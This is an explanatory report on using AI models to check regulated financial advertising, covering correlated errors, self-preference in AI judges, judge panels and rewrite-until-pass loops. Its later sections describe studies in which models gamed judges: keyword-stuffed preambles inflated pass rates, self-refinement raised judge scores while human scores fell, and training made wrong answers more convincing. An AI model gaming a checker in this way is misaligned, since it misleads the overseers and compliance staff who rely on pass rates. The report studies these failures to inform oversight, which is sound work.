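More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. On the first set of questions, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 13 percentage points to their agreement on wrong answers, while having the same developer added only two. On the second set, sharing a developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy. Mistakes in the official answers could explain part of the pattern, because two accurate models would agree whenever the official answer was wrong, but such mistakes are unlikely to account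 for agreement as high as 60%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models, whose correct answers counted as wrong whenever the judge had made a mistake. A checker can therefore give a generator too high a score even when the checker is the stronger model.

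Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same tendency when judges read free-text answers. They first measured how similar two models' answers were on multiple-choice questions, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The adjustment matters because two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

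Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without showing them the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

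The judges in that study were all standard language models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found little sign that a checker with a different design makes different errors. They compared two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, with language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The material included chemistry answers, student essays and chatbot conversations, all marked by humans.

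Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of the errors that each decision model had been most confident about and checked how three language-model judges had decided the same cases. The judges repeated 96.0% of the errors made by one decision model, Jev, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. They repeated 86.5% of the errors made by the other, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive judges from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

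Some of the "errors" are debatable. Several people had marked 72 of the items that Jev supposedly got wrong, and they had disagreed among themselves on 62 of those. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human markers followed conventions that weren't in the models' instructions. That would be a serious problem in compliance too, because a firm's reviewers may know how a regulator interprets "balanced" without having written it down. Every AI checker, whatever its design, would then make the same mistake.

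The study also weakens the case for running a small classifier on every draft and sending only the doubtful ones to a stronger judge. These combinations could often match the best language-model judge for less than half the cost. But with the cheaper judges, they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. The stronger judge might well have missed the same violations as the classifier.

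### The missing test for compliance

None of these studies tested regulated communications, and the correlation for compliance could be higher or lower. Lu and colleagues found that checking helps most with mathematics and logic, where confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. Checking a factual answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it. Sadhu and colleagues found that models' verdicts hardly changed when the rule was missing, so giving a checker the rule may not bring its task closer to the mathematical case. If both models rely on what they learned in training, the checker will probably share the generator's out-of-date knowledge.

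The best test would have several generators draft the same regulated communications and several checkers review every draft, with experts labelling the violations. A firm could then compare each checker's recall across generators. No published study appears to have done this. Dou and colleagues believe that FinGuard's test set was the first for detecting breaches of financial regulation, so the lack of more detailed experiments isn't surprising. FinGuard would be a useful checker to include because it is derived from Qwen and may share more errors with a Qwen generator than with others.

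*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing reviews by the model that wrote the material with reviews by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, a mix of software code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Song could not verify some of the records from the Claude reviews. The experiment also compares reviewers only on planted errors, so it doesn't show whether Claude misses the mistakes it makes naturally.

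### Errors from shared information

Two models can also fail together because they read the same wrong information. Suppose a fund's annual charge has risen from 0.5% to 0.75%, but the marketing department's fact sheet still gives the old figure. The generator copies 0.5% into an advertisement. The checker compares the advertisement with the same fact sheet and passes it, as a better model would.

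Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, separated this effect from the choice of model. They studied software that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a file. Two AI verifiers had to approve each proposed action. The tests varied whether the verifiers used the same model and whether they read the same data source or the second read an independent one. Many of the unsafe proposals came from out-of-date data. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both verifiers approved.

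| | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model, partly because Zheng and colleagues deliberately introduced faults in the data. The verifiers also rejected more safe proposals when they used the independent source, and for one of them the rate rose from 12% to 27%. Both verifiers were very small, with about 4 billion parameters each. The independent source did not produce the same benefit in an additional test on financial questions.

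Checking against a second source still makes sense for facts that change, such as fees and interest rates. A checker that takes the fund's charge from the administrator's records could catch an outdated fact sheet. But if the records and the fact sheet both come from the same spreadsheet, comparing them won't reveal errors in that spreadsheet.

### Panels of judges

A firm that distrusts one judge might combine the verdicts of several. The benefit depends on how far the judges' errors are correlated with each other. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula. For *J* judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the error in their average score is:

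σ² × (1 + (*J* − 1)*r*) ÷ *J*

With independent judges, it would be σ² ÷ *J*. The effective number of judges is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

effective number = *J* ÷ (1 + (*J* − 1)*r*)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.67 independent judges (5 ÷ 3). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 2, which is 1 divided by the correlation.

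In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled, and treated the most common human label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority verdict was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than the majority verdict.

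Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and varied the randomness of the answers, but the effective number stayed close to 2.2. It fell to 1.94 when the judges were asked to reason step by step, and to 1.93 when only the best judge from each family was kept. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

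The items were unusually ambiguous, because Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. The human labels may also use a different definition of "contradiction" from the models. Over-use of that label accounted for about half of the mistakes on items that every judge got wrong. But ten people would have been equivalent to roughly four to six independent judges on the same datasets, so ambiguity can't fully explain the result.

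Panels of AI judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel was more accurate than any of its members. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt.

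These studies mostly combine judges by average or majority. A compliance department can instead send a draft to a person if any checker flags it. Suppose two checkers each miss 15% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of compliant drafts, with a correlation of 0.4 in both kinds of error. By the joint-failure formula, both checkers miss 7.4% of violations, and at least one flags 7.9% of compliant drafts. Compared with using one checker, the firm halves its misses but raises about 60% more false alarms, which may be a worthwhile trade. If the errors were independent, the miss rate would fall to 2.3%.

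With three or more checkers, even this calculation becomes unreliable. Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, if three checkers each miss 20% of violations and every pair has zero correlation, the share of violations that all three miss could be anywhere from 0% to 4%. It would be 0.8% if their errors were completely independent. In Chen's test of 67 models on mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted by a standard statistical model of the correlations. That figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that nearly every model fails on the same few items.

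### Why agreement can't reveal a common error

Even when all the judges on a panel agree, their verdict can be wrong. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still much more accurate than divided ones, so disagreement is a useful warning.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can solve this. Leaving aside any fixed bias of each judge, they treat each score as the true quality of the text plus that judge's error:

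score = true quality + error

Suppose three judges give an advertisement 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. Its true quality could be 8, with errors of 0, 0 and −1, or 3, with errors of +5, +5 and +4. Both cases produce the same scores, and therefore the same disagreement between the judges. Subtracting any amount from the true quality and adding it to every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Averaging the scores reduces errors that differ between judges but does not reduce an error they all share. To detect a shared error, the firm needs outside evidence or a justified assumption about how the judges behave.

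A stronger AI judge may not be good enough as outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the reference score look exactly like an error shared by all the judges being tested. A reference model that makes the same mistake as the judges would hide it. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two references with unrelated errors, preferably references of different kinds, such as an exact calculation and a separate judge. An exact calculation can settle whether a quoted return is correct, but checking whether an advertisement is balanced will usually require an expert label as the outside evidence.

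Knight and Leveson describe proposals by supporters of N-version programming to test safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they matched. This would have avoided having to work out the correct outputs, but it would have hidden every error the versions shared. A firm makes the same mistake if it reports its AI checker's pass rate for AI drafts as a compliance rate.

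### When many firms use the same models

Firms can also share errors with each other. One vendor, Adclear, supplies checkers to at least five financial firms. Firms that choose different vendors may still depend on the same few underlying models.

Suppose 20 firms each draft an advertisement that leaves out the same required information, and each firm's checker has a 15% chance of missing the violation. On average, three of the advertisements will get through. If the checkers fail independently, there is almost no chance that all 20 will. If every firm uses the same checker and gets the same verdict, there is a 15% chance that all 20 get through and an 85% chance that none does. The average is still three, but a single miss now affects the whole market. Customers who compare several firms would then find the same omission everywhere and might take it as normal.

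Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Each firm in the simulation ranked real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model to rank the CVs, about 20% got none. Not all of this is error, because good models should partly agree about who is suitable. But even when firms chose their models separately, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

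A firm that buys its generator from one supplier and its checker from another could unknowingly get two very similar models. In the same study, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

One advantage of a common checker is that once someone finds an error in it, the vendor can correct it for every customer at once, whereas separate checkers would each need correcting. But someone has to find the error first, and other firms' checkers won't help if they all have the same weakness. Regulators that monitor advertising with AI, as Britain's Advertising Standards Authority does, will also miss the advertisements those checkers wrongly passed if their own software makes the same mistakes.

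## Whether a checker favours text from its own model

A firm that already pays for one AI model may use it both to draft promotions and to check them. The checker then has the same weaknesses as the drafter, so it is more likely to miss the drafter's errors than a different model would be. It might also be too lenient with text that resembles its own, and pass faults it could have recognised.

### How self-preference differs from shared error

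Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate text from its own model or model family higher than the text deserves. The judge would flag the same fault in text by a person or another model, but the source or style of the draft makes it more lenient. This differs from a shared error, where the judge passes a bad draft because it lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong.

The generator and the checker share an error if neither has learned that an offer of six free months must state when charges begin. The generator leaves the date out, and the checker would pass the same omission in anyone's advertisement. The checker shows self-preference if it flags an unsupported "secure 7% a year" in a copywriter's advertisement but passes it in a draft written in its own model's usual style.

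In practice, a checker's bias towards its own model's text is hard to separate from real differences in quality. Models differ in how well they write and in the mistakes they make, so a checker is rarely given the same fault in text from two models.

### The dispute over measurement

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) brought the idea to prominence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They tested three models on news summaries and found that models better at recognising their own summaries tended to favour them more.

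However, a judge that prefers its own text may be right. If it wrote the better summary 70% of the time, choosing its own summary 70% of the time is no sign of bias. Later researchers therefore used questions with known answers and counted only the cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this overstates the bias. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it difficult, and may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Their check has three steps:

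1. Show the judge its own wrong answer beside a correct one, and record the probability that it chooses its own.
2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability that it chooses that one.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

On a set of multiple-choice questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%. This was 19 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers, so some self-preference remained. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.5%, but the difference from other models' wrong answers was only 0.3 points.

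Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this check, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured bias remained, and about half of the tests lost statistical significance. The larger Qwen models still showed a clear effect on several tasks. The check may remove too much of the bias, because if the replacement answer comes from the judge's own model family, a preference for the whole family partly cancels out.

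The other 90% should not reassure a compliance department, because the judges still chose those wrong answers. Without any self-preference, the Qwen judge would still have chosen a wrong answer about 43% of the time. Many misses that look like self-preference are probably ordinary ones that the checker would make whichever model wrote the draft.

### Preference for the model family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) measured judges' preferences between model families without letting any judge rate its own text. Four judges, one from each of four open-model families, compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with a tie counted as half a win.

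| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate with its own family's judge | Average win rate with the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The differences, calculated from unrounded figures, averaged 6.7 points. Comparing different judges on the same answers shows that the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally. Comparing each judge's treatment of its own family with its treatment of the others would be misleading, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. On that comparison, the Qwen judge would seem strongly biased, since it gave Qwen answers a win rate of 62% and other families' answers 46%, while the Yi judge treated both about equally.

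Familiar wording seems to explain much of the effect. On average, the judges assigned each word fragment about twice the probability in their own family's text as in other text. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the family effect fell by 61% but was still statistically significant. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

### Hiding the author's name

If judges respond to familiar wording, removing the author's name from a draft should make little difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one.

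On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce this bias. On 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the names attached, and the bias was 1.15 places, compared with 1.24 when the names were hidden.

These figures do not reliably rank the judges. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias could not have been much larger than the 0.97 places measured. Doctors have also not finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that disagreed with the others about its own answer may sometimes have been right.

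### A shared taste for AI-written text

A judge might favour text written by any company's model if judges are drawn to a familiar style and models write in similar styles. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found such a preference in a setting close to advertising. The researchers took 109 products from a shopping website and had models write new descriptions from lists of each product's features. Five models then had to recommend a product by choosing between the original description and the AI version.

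The models chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time on average, while human raters chose it 36% of the time. The human figure is imprecise because only six people rated each type of text. The models also favoured GPT-4's versions of film summaries and scientific abstracts, but the gap between models and people was smaller.

Yu (2025) pointed out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the texts carried no author labels, so the models may not have been reacting to AI authorship as such. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reply to Yu et al* that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions. That makes it less likely that the models were simply rejecting amateur writing.

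The five models that chose between the texts had also written the AI versions, so the same data can be used to test whether each favoured its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found almost no sign that they did. For products, models preferred their own descriptions to human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions to human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of text, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

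This doesn't necessarily contradict the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found. Their judges chose between two AI-written answers, while these models chose between an AI text and a human one. All AI text may look about equally familiar to a model when the alternative is human writing.

For a firm that uses both copywriters and a generator, models' shared preference for AI text could matter more than self-preference. A checker might be more lenient with AI drafts than with human drafts containing the same fault, and the firm would wrongly conclude that its generator was more compliant. But the study used models that are now old, and it had them recommend products, which is a different task from applying a rule.

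### Verdicts of pass or fail

A compliance checker usually assesses one draft at a time, so evidence from rankings may not apply. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. It probably scored every answer strictly. With a fixed pass mark, it might have failed more of its own answers than the other judges would have.

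The most relevant evidence comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 models judge one another's work, and their own, against individual criteria with a yes or no answer. For each judge they calculated a ratio:

ratio = share of its own failures that it passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

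Both shares are miss rates, so a ratio of 1.3 means the judge's miss rate is 30% higher for its own model's failures than for other companies'. The table gives the ratio for the largest judge in each of the five families, with 95% intervals for the first test.

| Judge | Following instructions | Computer code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 | 0.71 |
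| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 | 0.93 |

The instruction test is the most useful comparison for simple compliance rules. Judges checked whether a text met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant. A checker that misses 150 of 1,000 violations in other models' drafts would miss 162 of 1,000 in its own model's drafts at a ratio of 1.08, and 195 at a ratio of 1.3.

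GPT-5's ratio of 20 for code needs more caution. A ratio that high is possible only if the judge misses fewer than 5% of other models' failures, so the number of misses may still be small. The ratio may also be largely due to GPT-5 repeating its own mistakes, since a model that misunderstood a programming problem while writing the code could easily misunderstand it again while checking. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, and the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups. But they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all 12 judges, which wouldn't reveal a misunderstanding specific to GPT-5.

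On medical advice, the bias was larger for criteria that described a fault and for subjective matters such as communication, and smaller for following instructions. If the same holds in compliance, a checker would be more biased when deciding whether an advertisement is misleading than when looking for a required phrase. However, a majority vote of AI judges set the standard in this test, so the finding depends on models' opinions of what counts as a failure.

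*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child-safety benchmark, also used a verdict close to pass or fail. Three AI judges decided whether chatbots' responses to 500 risky prompts were acceptable. Failure rates under each judge showed no strong pattern of self-preference, but a regression that allowed for each judge's strictness and each chatbot's quality found a modest effect. The odds that a judge would call a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when a model from its own family had written it. If an unrelated judge had a 30% chance of flagging a response, a related one would have about a 23% chance.

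The reported probability of getting this result by chance, 2 in a billion, is probably too low because the regression used 7,489 verdicts from only 15 pairings of judge and chatbot, three of which were within a family. Żatuchin shows the risk in the product, abstract and film data, where self-preference looked highly significant when every choice was treated as independent, but the evidence disappeared when whole pairings of writer and judge were compared.

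A better judge isn't necessarily less biased towards its own text. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers that two other AI models had scored as nearly equal, and found that stronger models were not reliably less biased. Pombal and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 more reasoning effort raised its accuracy on the instruction test from 84% to 92%, but also raised its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

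Checking one rule at a time, as the Capital One and Erste Bank systems do, doesn't reliably reduce the bias either. Yang and colleagues reduced it by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity. But Pombal and colleagues found that judges giving pass-or-fail verdicts were slightly more biased when given one criterion at a time than when given all the criteria together.

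### What changing vendor can fix

Using a checker from a different model family from the generator's should remove self-preference. On the instruction test, that would prevent between none and about a third of the checker's misses, depending on the model. The change is worthwhile only if the new checker misses fewer violations overall. If the current checker misses 19.5% of violations in its own model's drafts, a replacement that misses 22% would be worse, even with no self-preference.

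Moving to another model from the same company may not help. On code, GPT-5 marked failures by gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as passes about 12 times as often as failures by unrelated models. The firm also needs to know which underlying model a vendor's compliance product uses. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that a judge can favour models trained on its own output. A bank that trains a small drafting model on GPT's output and then checks the drafts with GPT might have the same problem.

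Changing vendor won't remove a bias towards AI-written text, or mistakes, that models from different companies share. Rewriting drafts in a neutral style before checking them might reduce the bias. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. In compliance, though, the checker would then judge text that the firm doesn't intend to publish, and the rewriting could remove a misleading emphasis that is still in the original.

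## Rewriting a draft until it passes

A checker's miss rate normally describes one reading of one draft. But a firm can also send the checker's objections back to the generator for revision, and repeat this until the checker passes the draft. This loop corrects many obvious mistakes without taking up anyone's time, but it also gives a draft that still breaks the rule several chances to pass.

### Removing a violation or only its signs

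Suppose a fund invests in corporate bonds, so its income varies and investors can lose money. The checker flags the first draft below for promising a return, and the generator could respond in two ways.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| First draft | "Earn a guaranteed 7% a year with our income fund." |
| Only the signs removed | "With our income fund, you can count on 7% a year. Capital at risk." |
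| Violation removed | "Our income fund pays out the interest from its bonds. Payments vary, and you could get back less than you invested." |

The second version drops the word "guaranteed" and adds a risk warning, but it still promises 7%. A checker that relies on typical wording might pass it. The third version removes the promise, which was probably the most persuasive part of the advertisement.

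The second version can get published even if nobody intends to deceive. If the generator produces rewrites of both kinds, the loop discards the violations that the checker detects and keeps the ones it misses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes the same mechanism in models trained against a judge, where training reinforces a flawed pattern only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it.

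The Chinese company Tencent uses a system of this kind on its advertising platform. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite the text of rejected video advertisements, with the platform's own violation detector supplying the main reward. Training raised the share of rewrites that counted as compliant from 50.3% to 85.5%. After training, the share was 98.9% for superlatives such as "best", which a rewrite can often just delete, but only 76.2% for misleading exaggeration.

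To produce training examples, another model compared failed rewrites with successful ones and noted what had made the difference. Its instructions warned about synonym swaps that remain violations, such as changing "No.1" to "First Choice". But if the detector missed such a swap, the rewrite counted as a success, and the comparison could not reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues describe no human check of compliance, so the 85.5% may partly reflect a better fit to the detector.

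### Ten chances to pass

Suppose every rewrite still contains the violation, and the checker has a 15% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* rewrites passes is:

1 − 0.85ⁿ

By that calculation, a checker that stops 85% of violations on a single reading would let through 15% of them in one attempt, 39% within three and 80% within ten.

Real attempts are not independent, because they are versions of the same advertisement under the same rule. If the checker always misses the same 15% of violations, however the generator words them, and always catches the rest, a violation is no more likely to get through in ten attempts than in one. In an intermediate case, the checker might have a 55% chance of passing each rewrite for a fifth of the drafts and a 5% chance for the others. The average is still 15%, but the chance that a draft gets through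 in ten attempts is 52%. Variation between drafts always makes this chance lower than it would be if every draft were equally likely to pass, as long as the average stays the same and the attempts on each draft are independent.

Feedback has the opposite effect. Each objection gives the generator information about what the checker rejects, so later rewrites may be more likely to pass. If a violating draft had a 15% chance of passing on the first attempt, and that chance rose by five percentage points with each rewrite, 99% of such drafts would pass within ten attempts. A firm can't know which effect is stronger without testing its own loop.

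Running the checker ten times on one unchanged draft and taking the majority verdict is different from rewriting the draft until it passes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeated independent checks of the same answer, which can make a verdict more reliable, from sampling new answers, which is a search for one that passes. But repeated checks don't help if an AI judge makes the same mistake every time.

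The 80% also leaves out the loop's main benefit, which is that many rewrites do fix the violation. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula, derived for mathematical answers, that includes both outcomes. Let *a* be the chance that a rewrite is compliant and *e* the chance that the checker passes a rewrite that isn't. If the checker passes every compliant rewrite, the share of passed rewrites that still contain a violation is:

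(1 − *a*)*e* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*)

When *e* is 15%, this share is 13% if half of the rewrites fix the problem. If only one in 20 does, perhaps because the generator can't identify what information is missing, the share is 74%.

When some violations are easy to fix and others are hard, a draft that passes only after many rewrites is especially suspect. The next table starts with 1,000 drafts that the checker has rejected. For 800 of them, each rewrite has a 50% chance of fixing the violation, and for the other 200 the chance is 5%.

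| Attempt | Fixed and passed | Passed with the violation | Share of passes still in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 88 | 18% |
| 2 | 178 | 49 | 21% |
| 3 | 79 | 29 | 27% |
| 4 to 10 | 74 | 68 | 48% |

The generator fixes most of the easy drafts early, so later attempts are mainly on difficult ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code, where models kept trying until a program passed its tests. Programs that passed on later attempts were more likely to be wrong, and when wrong programs carried a penalty, further attempts could do more harm than good.

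### Choosing the best-scoring draft

A generator can write several drafts instead of revising one, and the firm can use the draft that the judges score highest. That draft's score will probably be too high, because a draft can win by being good or because the judges overrated it.

Afrin and Shihab proved a limit on this effect. When a panel's average score decides between *K* candidates, the winner's expected overstatement is at most:

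*b* + √(2*v* log *K*)

*b* is any fixed bias in the panel's scores for that task, which raises every candidate's score equally and so doesn't affect which one wins. The logarithm is natural. *v* describes how widely the panel's average error varies between candidates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, *v* can be their variance, which depends on the effective number of judges.

Suppose five judges score drafts out of 10. Each judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, and the average correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, so *v* is 0.6. With no fixed bias, the limit on the overstatement is 1.7 points for ten drafts and 2.4 points for 100. If the judges' errors were independent, *v* would be 0.2 and the limit for ten drafts would be about 1 point. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of drafts, and correlation between judges can matter more than a few extra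 drafts.

The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance *v*, a condition known as sub-Gaussian. For any positive number λ, the expected value of the largest of the *K* errors is then at most:

(log *K*) ÷ λ + λ*v* ÷ 2

Minimizing this over λ gives √(2*v* log *K*). The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so the same bound applies to it. The candidates don't have to be independent.

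The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the limit. The draft with the largest error may be too poor to win, and the formula overestimates the largest error when there are few drafts. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that for four independent normal errors with a variance of 1, the formula gives 1.67, while the true expected maximum is 1.03. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

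In a draft-check-revise loop, each new draft depends on earlier scores. The limit still holds, but only if, after every round, the judges' errors still average zero and their spread stays within the same bound. This assumption is difficult to meet because a generator that learns which phrases the judges overrate would break it.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on school mathematics problems, with up to 32 candidate answers per problem from a very small model. Averaging the five judges' scores reduced the overstatement by 0.107 on the study's score scale compared with single judges, but raised the share of problems where the chosen answer was correct by only 2.8 percentage points. With 32 candidates, the panel chose a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates.

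They then tried to calculate a guaranteed limit from real data, using 80 pairs of answers. The limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and a precise one would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs. A compliance department can use the formula to understand why the winning score is inflated, but not to certify a particular advertisement. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found that AI judges were less accurate at finding the one sound piece of research among several flawed ones than at comparing two pieces.

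### Experiments with revision and training

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest early test of the loop. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times each, using scores and comments from a second copy of GPT-3.5 that acted as judge. People then scored the essays against the same written criteria. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth, detail and style stalled or declined.

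The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and current models are much better than either. A more lasting finding is that the effect depended on how many earlier rounds the writer and judge each saw. When they saw the same number, their shared history seemed to lead them to misread the criteria in the same way. When they saw different numbers, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The scores from a separate copy of the judge that read each essay in isolation also stayed close to the human scores.

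The evidence closest to compliance work comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that review contracts and company policies. An AI optimiser rewrote the reviewing model's instructions and kept changes that scored better. One judge compared the model's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser added a standard preamble full of those keywords, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at finding faulty clauses. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases and each pass rate comes from one run, though such a large rise is hard to attribute to chance.

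Training a model against a judge selects for the judge's approval much more strongly than a few rewrites do. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had a small Qwen model answer mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing a solution, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to other companies' models. A panel of models from three families, which accepted an answer only if every model passed it, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after.

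Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step. When the model was allowed to, it got most problems right, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to around 10 percentage points. Similarly, a generator that rarely breaks the rules makes fewer errors that rewriting could hide. The gap also appeared without training, when a judge picked the best of several answers.

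A better judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy checklists for medical and scientific answers. Three stronger AI models then reviewed each item that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge for medical answers, the share of these items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

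The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a requirement with several parts. Capital One's fee rule also has several parts, so a checker could pass a rewrite that discloses the waiver but omits the date the fee starts.

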